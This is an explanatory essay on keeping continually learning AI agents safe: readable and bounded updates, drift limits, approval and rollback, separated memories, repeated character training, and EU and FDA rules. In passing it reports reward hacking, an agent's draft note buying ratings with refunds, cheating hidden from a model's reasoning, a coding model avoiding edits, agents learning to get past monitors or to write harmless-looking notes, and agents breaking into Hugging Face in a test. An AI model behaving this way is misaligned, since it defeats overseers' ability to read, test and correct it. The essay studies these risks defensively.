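Chan hopes that a model could learn freely while its basic values stay fixed. A more cautious developer would assume that this may fail and restrict the learning itself. They would make each update readable, limit how much it can change the model, approve it before it takes effect, and keep a way to undo it. They would also keep different users' memories separate and repeat the model's alignment training.

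Most of these ideas apply to AI agents in general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists legibility, interruptibility and validated deployment among ten principles for managing agents, and says that the evidence and practice behind the ten vary a lot in maturity. These principles are harder to follow when an agent keeps learning, because the agent that the developer has to read, test and interrupt keeps changing.

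### Readable updates and bounded updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that all the risks it discusses are much more severe when updates are inscrutable and unbounded. A legible update is a learned change that people can read directly, such as a plain-text note. A bounded update can move the system only a limited distance from the version its developer tested. Both properties come in degrees, and an update can have one without the other. For example, the notes in Shao and colleagues' experiments were in plain English, yet they made an agent much less likely to refuse harmful programming requests. A small LoRA patch might be unreadable but change behaviour very little.

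One useful limit on notes is that deleting them restores the tested model. When the weights change, the developer needs some measure of how far the model has moved from the tested version, and KL divergence is an obvious candidate.

A limit on how much each update can change a model still lets small changes add up if the developer measures each update from the previous version. Suppose a tested model refuses 99% of requests for malware, and the developer accepts any update with a KL divergence of at most 0.005 from the previous version on such requests. An update that lowers the refusal rate to 98% has a divergence of about 0.003, so it passes, as does the next one, which lowers the rate to 97%. After 20 such one-point drops, the model refuses only 79% of the requests, and its divergence from the tested version is about 0.19, nearly 40 times the limit. If the developer had measured every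 update from the tested version, the second one would have been rejected.

An average over all requests can still hide the problem. If only one request in 1,000 is about malware, the whole decline adds about 0.0002 to the average divergence, so the developer has to measure dangerous requests separately. Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that KL divergence did not consistently predict forgetting, which is another reason to keep testing the behaviour itself.

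A useful learning model will eventually reach any fixed limit on how far it can change. The developer can then stop the learning, or test the current version thoroughly and measure further change from there. Each new starting point allows more drift from the original, so a few requirements, such as the refusal rate for malware requests, probably need thresholds that never change.

### One update, from draft to rollback

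Suppose an online shop's customer-service agent keeps notes, and each week its developer trains a small patch on work that followed the approved notes. After several complaints about missing parcels, the agent drafts this note: "Customers with missing parcels give five stars if refunded at once, so don't check the order. Ms Okafor of 12 Mill Lane was delighted."

The draft has no effect yet, and the agent keeps working from its old notes. A reviewer rejects the draft because it includes an instruction to buy good ratings with refunds, as the simulated agent in the study by Shao and colleagues learned to do. The draft would also expose one customer's address to every other customer's agent.

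The agent tries again: "The courier's tracking page marks parcels as delivered a day before they arrive. If a parcel hasn't arrived, wait 24 hours before refunding." The reviewer approves this version for the shop's shared notes. Ms Okafor's details stay in her own record, which the scaffold opens only when she is the customer.

At the end of the week, the developer trains the patch on a copy of the model. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) recommends running a full set of regression tests against a frozen record of earlier behaviour before redeploying a retrained model, and keeping the old checkpoint for rollback. It recommends this because retraining the whole model overwrites every weight, so new data can disturb any task. A patch is easier to remove, but it too can affect unrelated answers. Here the patched model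 stays within its distance limit and passes the old tests, so the developer gives it to 5% of customers.

Three days later the shop notices that this version is telling people whose card has been charged twice to wait 24 hours. The note was only about parcels, but training on it has made the model tell customers to wait when they have other problems too. The developer removes the patch and restores the earlier checkpoint.

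Undoing the patch isn't quite enough, because the agent may have written new notes while the patch was active, such as "Always wait a day before discussing money", and these would bring the mistake back. The developer therefore needs a record of which version wrote each note. Restoring a checkpoint also discards anything good learned since, and it can't unsend messages that customers have already received.

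Cursor follows part of this procedure when it updates Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, says that the company tests each new version, including on its own programming benchmark, and releases it only if it finds no significant regressions. Cursor discovered Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits through monitoring rather than these tests. It saw that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Tests for lost skills seem likely to miss a new habit that nobody thought to measure.

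### Who approves, and whose memories

If there were hundreds of thousands of new versions a day, as Chan imagines, people could not read every update. Another model would have to do most of the reviewing and pass doubtful cases to a person. Subramani and colleagues see no large loss of capability from withholding an update until a monitor has approved the output it comes from. That seems plausible for learning that can wait a few minutes. But oversight protocols in which one model monitors another become harder to run, because an agent that learns from the monitor's decisions is in effect training to get past it.

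Keeping memories separate limits how far a bad lesson can spread. Subramani and colleagues worry most about opaque memories that many copies share, because it would be hard to see a harmful value spreading through them. Complete separation would be wasteful, though, since every customer's agent would have to make the same mistakes. In the example, the lesson about the courier could be shared outside one conversation only as a general note that a reviewer had read.

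Customers' contributions are harder to keep separate in the weights. When a developer pools feedback from thousands of customers into one update, it can't simply remove one customer's contribution. A separate patch for each customer would solve this but give the developer thousands of versions to test. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring ways to adapt Composer to particular organisations, which would make this a practical question for the company.

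### Learning written as instructions

In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) studied a version of the question of how much a model could learn if everything it learned had to be readable. They used GEPA, which also appeared in the comparison of eight methods. In GEPA, one model attempts many tasks under a set of instructions, and a program scores its answers. A second model reads the answers and scores and proposes better instructions, and the cycle repeats with the best ones. The weights don't change, so whatever the system learns ought to be in the instructions.

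Biddulph and Carroll deliberately gave it flawed rewards on three tasks:

- Half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint suggesting a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint.
- The model linked words into a chain and then criticised its own work, but admitting a flaw could lower its score.
- Simulated users described delusions or wild ideas. The reward favoured agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice uncritically in the past, and correcting the more sceptical ones.

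On the third task, one set of optimised instructions described the whole scheme, telling the model to check whether the user consulted professionals, then to debunk sceptical users' suspicions and confirm trusting users' suspicions. Models trained on the same task with reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they treated the two groups differently. On all three tasks, instructions that led to frequent cheating usually described the cheating, and did so more consistently than the trained models' reasoning.

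The researchers then had a language model delete the objectionable lines. Scores on the flawed reward generally fell, while scores on what they wanted rose. Being able to delete specific lines is an advantage over changing the weights, which doesn't allow this.

On two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Because the rewards were flawed, some of that gap may come from less successful cheating, so it is hard to say how much useful ability was lost by using the readable method. Showing GEPA examples from a model already trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap.

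Readable instructions can also have effects they don't describe. After one clean-up, the instructions still described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and this made it copy answers from a fake script more often. In the task with delusional users, advice to use words like "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make the model endorse the delusions. And if a model already cheats without being told to, the instructions may not mention it. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could spot odd leftovers in a single prompt. Spotting them would be much harder in thousands of notes that an agent had built up over a year.

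### Repeating the alignment training

Reviewing updates one at a time may not catch a gradual change in character, so Subramani and colleagues suggest that companies might also repeat some character training every day before redeploying a model that changes its weights. Lambert describes character training as post-training that puts traits, values and manner into the weights, and says it was largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. *A list of research directions in character training* describes a two-stage method. First, a stronger model answers with a written constitution in its context, and the student learns to prefer such answers. The student then trains on its own reflections about the constitution and on ten-turn conversations about it between two copies of itself.

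One reason to repeat character training is that its share of all training shrinks once it stops. Suppose a model gets 10,000 steps of character training before release and 1,000 steps of training on its job every day afterwards. After 100 days, character training makes up about 9% of the total, and its share keeps falling towards zero. Adding 50 steps of character training a day would keep the share from ever falling below about 5%. Steps are a crude measure of influence, but character training that ends at release will probably matter less and less as job training continues.

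Subramani and colleagues compare their suggested schedule to Cursor's. But Jackson and colleagues describe no character training, so Cursor's experience isn't evidence that the repetition would preserve a model's values.

Repeated alignment also has to avoid erasing earlier rounds. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) expresses the aim as a loss:

L = L_new + λR − γM

L_new measures how badly the model fits current preferences, and R measures how far it has moved from earlier aligned versions. M is an optional term for consolidating or recalling records of earlier preferences, and λ and γ set the weights of R and M. If λ is too small, the new round of alignment can erase the effects of earlier ones. If λ is too large, the model can't adapt when a law changes or an old rule turns out to be wrong.

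The most direct experiment is by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*. They trained models with 7 or 8 billion weights on six sets of preferences in a row, covering instructions, human-like answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. Their loss for each pair of answers is

L = −(1 − σ(r))² log σ(r)

where r measures how much training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, and σ turns r into a number between 0 and 1. The squared factor makes the model concentrate on pairs it gets wrong. With r = −2 the factor is about 0.78, while with r = 3 it is about 0.002, so a lesson the model has already learned hardly affects the weights. Li and colleagues also replay some earlier examples in each round.

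LifeAlign then edits the update itself. It removes the weakest components as noise and compares what remains with earlier updates. Suppose the earlier updates all changed one weight, and the new one would change that weight by 2 and another by 3. LifeAlign halves the overlapping part and keeps the rest, so the changes become 1 and 3. This is a crude way to resolve conflicts, because it halves the overlap whether the new update contradicts what the model learned earlier or repeats it.

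Another language model scored the answers of the Qwen version:

| Method | Average score after all six rounds | Average change on earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in sequence | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| Replay of earlier examples | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| L2P, which learns separate prompts | 34.0 | +3.3 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| All six sets together | 57.0 | not applicable |

L2P forgot nothing, but it had learned little. LifeAlign did about as well as training on everything together, and editing the updates reduced forgetting more than the new loss did. Results were similar when Li and colleagues changed the order of the rounds. With a Mistral model, scores on earlier rounds fell slightly, by 1.7 points.

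This is encouraging for a developer who wants to add a new rule without losing the old ones. But each of the six rounds used a prepared set of preferences. In deployment, the model would also be trained for its job, and that training might reward behaviour that alignment training discourages. The scores also measure the quality of ordinary answers, so they give little evidence of how the model would respond to someone trying to manipulate it. Li and colleagues list deployment in live systems as future work.

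### The pull towards looser designs

All these restrictions have drawbacks, and a company that skips them may get a better product. In *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), agents that updated their weights from experience applied more of what they learned to later situations and forgot less than agents that learned in context, though this was on a single adversarial task. *Position* (2026) goes further, arguing that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual and that the best deployed agents never stop adapting. It argues that training a system and then keeping it fixed only delays the problem.

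Subramani and colleagues think AI companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release agents whose updates are opaque and unbounded. Readable memory may be good enough for most office work, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that it will keep improving. But Subramani and colleagues expect open-source developers to release unbounded agents once continual learning is widespread. If those agents were much more capable, other companies would be tempted to release their own. Some of the hardest work, such as cancer research, might also need changes to the weights that nobody can bound in advance.

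Companies might keep their least restricted learning models for internal use and a few trusted partners, and regularly release tested snapshots to everyone else. This would protect ordinary customers from untested changes, but it would leave the most capable and least predictable systems inside the companies. That isn't obviously safe, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own tests.

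Competition could also favour readable memory if readable memory becomes established first. Companies would build tools for searching, sharing and debugging notes, and would then switch to an opaque method only if it were good enough to justify giving up those tools. I find this argument more persuasive if the opaque method has a small advantage than if it has a large one.

Readable memory still has the drawback that agents can easily copy notes to one another, but a developer can at least search for copied text and delete it.

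### What a learning model could make easier

If an agent stored its memory in plain language, overseers could read what it had learned before the agent acted on it, and a filter could check what the agent kept as well as what it read. Even some unreadable memories might be easier to interpret than ordinary weights. A Cartridge, for example, corresponds to a particular document.

A reader of the article by Subramani and colleagues suggested that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than its answers do, because it is harder to fake. That may be true at first, but if training rewards notes that pass review, the agent could learn to write notes that look harmless. Biddulph and Carroll's experiments included instructions with hidden effects, which show that harmless-looking text can still change behaviour.

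Developers might also be able to correct a learning model faster. When they find a mistake in a frozen model, the quick fix is usually to add a line to its instructions. A learning model could train on the correct response within a day, and this might carry over better to similar cases. Jackson and colleagues similarly treat each of Composer's attempts to exploit its reward as a bug report. Subramani and colleagues caution that a method that teaches new abilities well might not teach better behaviour equally well.

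An agent with a long memory could also give a fuller account of what it has done. Some researchers train models to confess to misbehaviour, but a model can lack the information it needs to confess if developers have removed its earlier reasoning from its context. A lasting record of its actions would help, provided the agent was honest about it.

### What the law requires after release

The European Union's AI Act has specific rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, but most coding assistants and shop assistants would fall outside these rules. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, feedback loops in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, and to deal with any that remain. For example, if a recruitment system learns from how well the people hired perform, and it wrongly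 ranks one group low, few people from that group get jobs and the system receives little of the evidence that would correct its ranking.

High-risk systems must also pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on the market. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43 does not count a change as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the first assessment.

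The recruitment company could therefore plan to retrain its system every month on new hiring results and specify how its accuracy may change. The plan would not cover promotions if the system began to decide those as well. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy* similarly says that retraining for the original task needs no review of intended use, while fine-tuning for a different task does.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

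The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new submission for each one. In its guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

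For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The protocol would specify the training images, the separate test images, and how many strokes the new version must detect before release. The guidance also allows for changes that software makes automatically and for versions that differ between hospitals, so it doesn't rule out a device that learns locally.

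Both legal systems favour bounded updates, because a company has to say in advance what may change. The developer of a stroke detector can feasibly do this. A general assistant might learn accounting from one customer and chemistry from another, and its developer could hardly list those changes before release. The developer could, however, promise that certain behaviours would stay within fixed limits.
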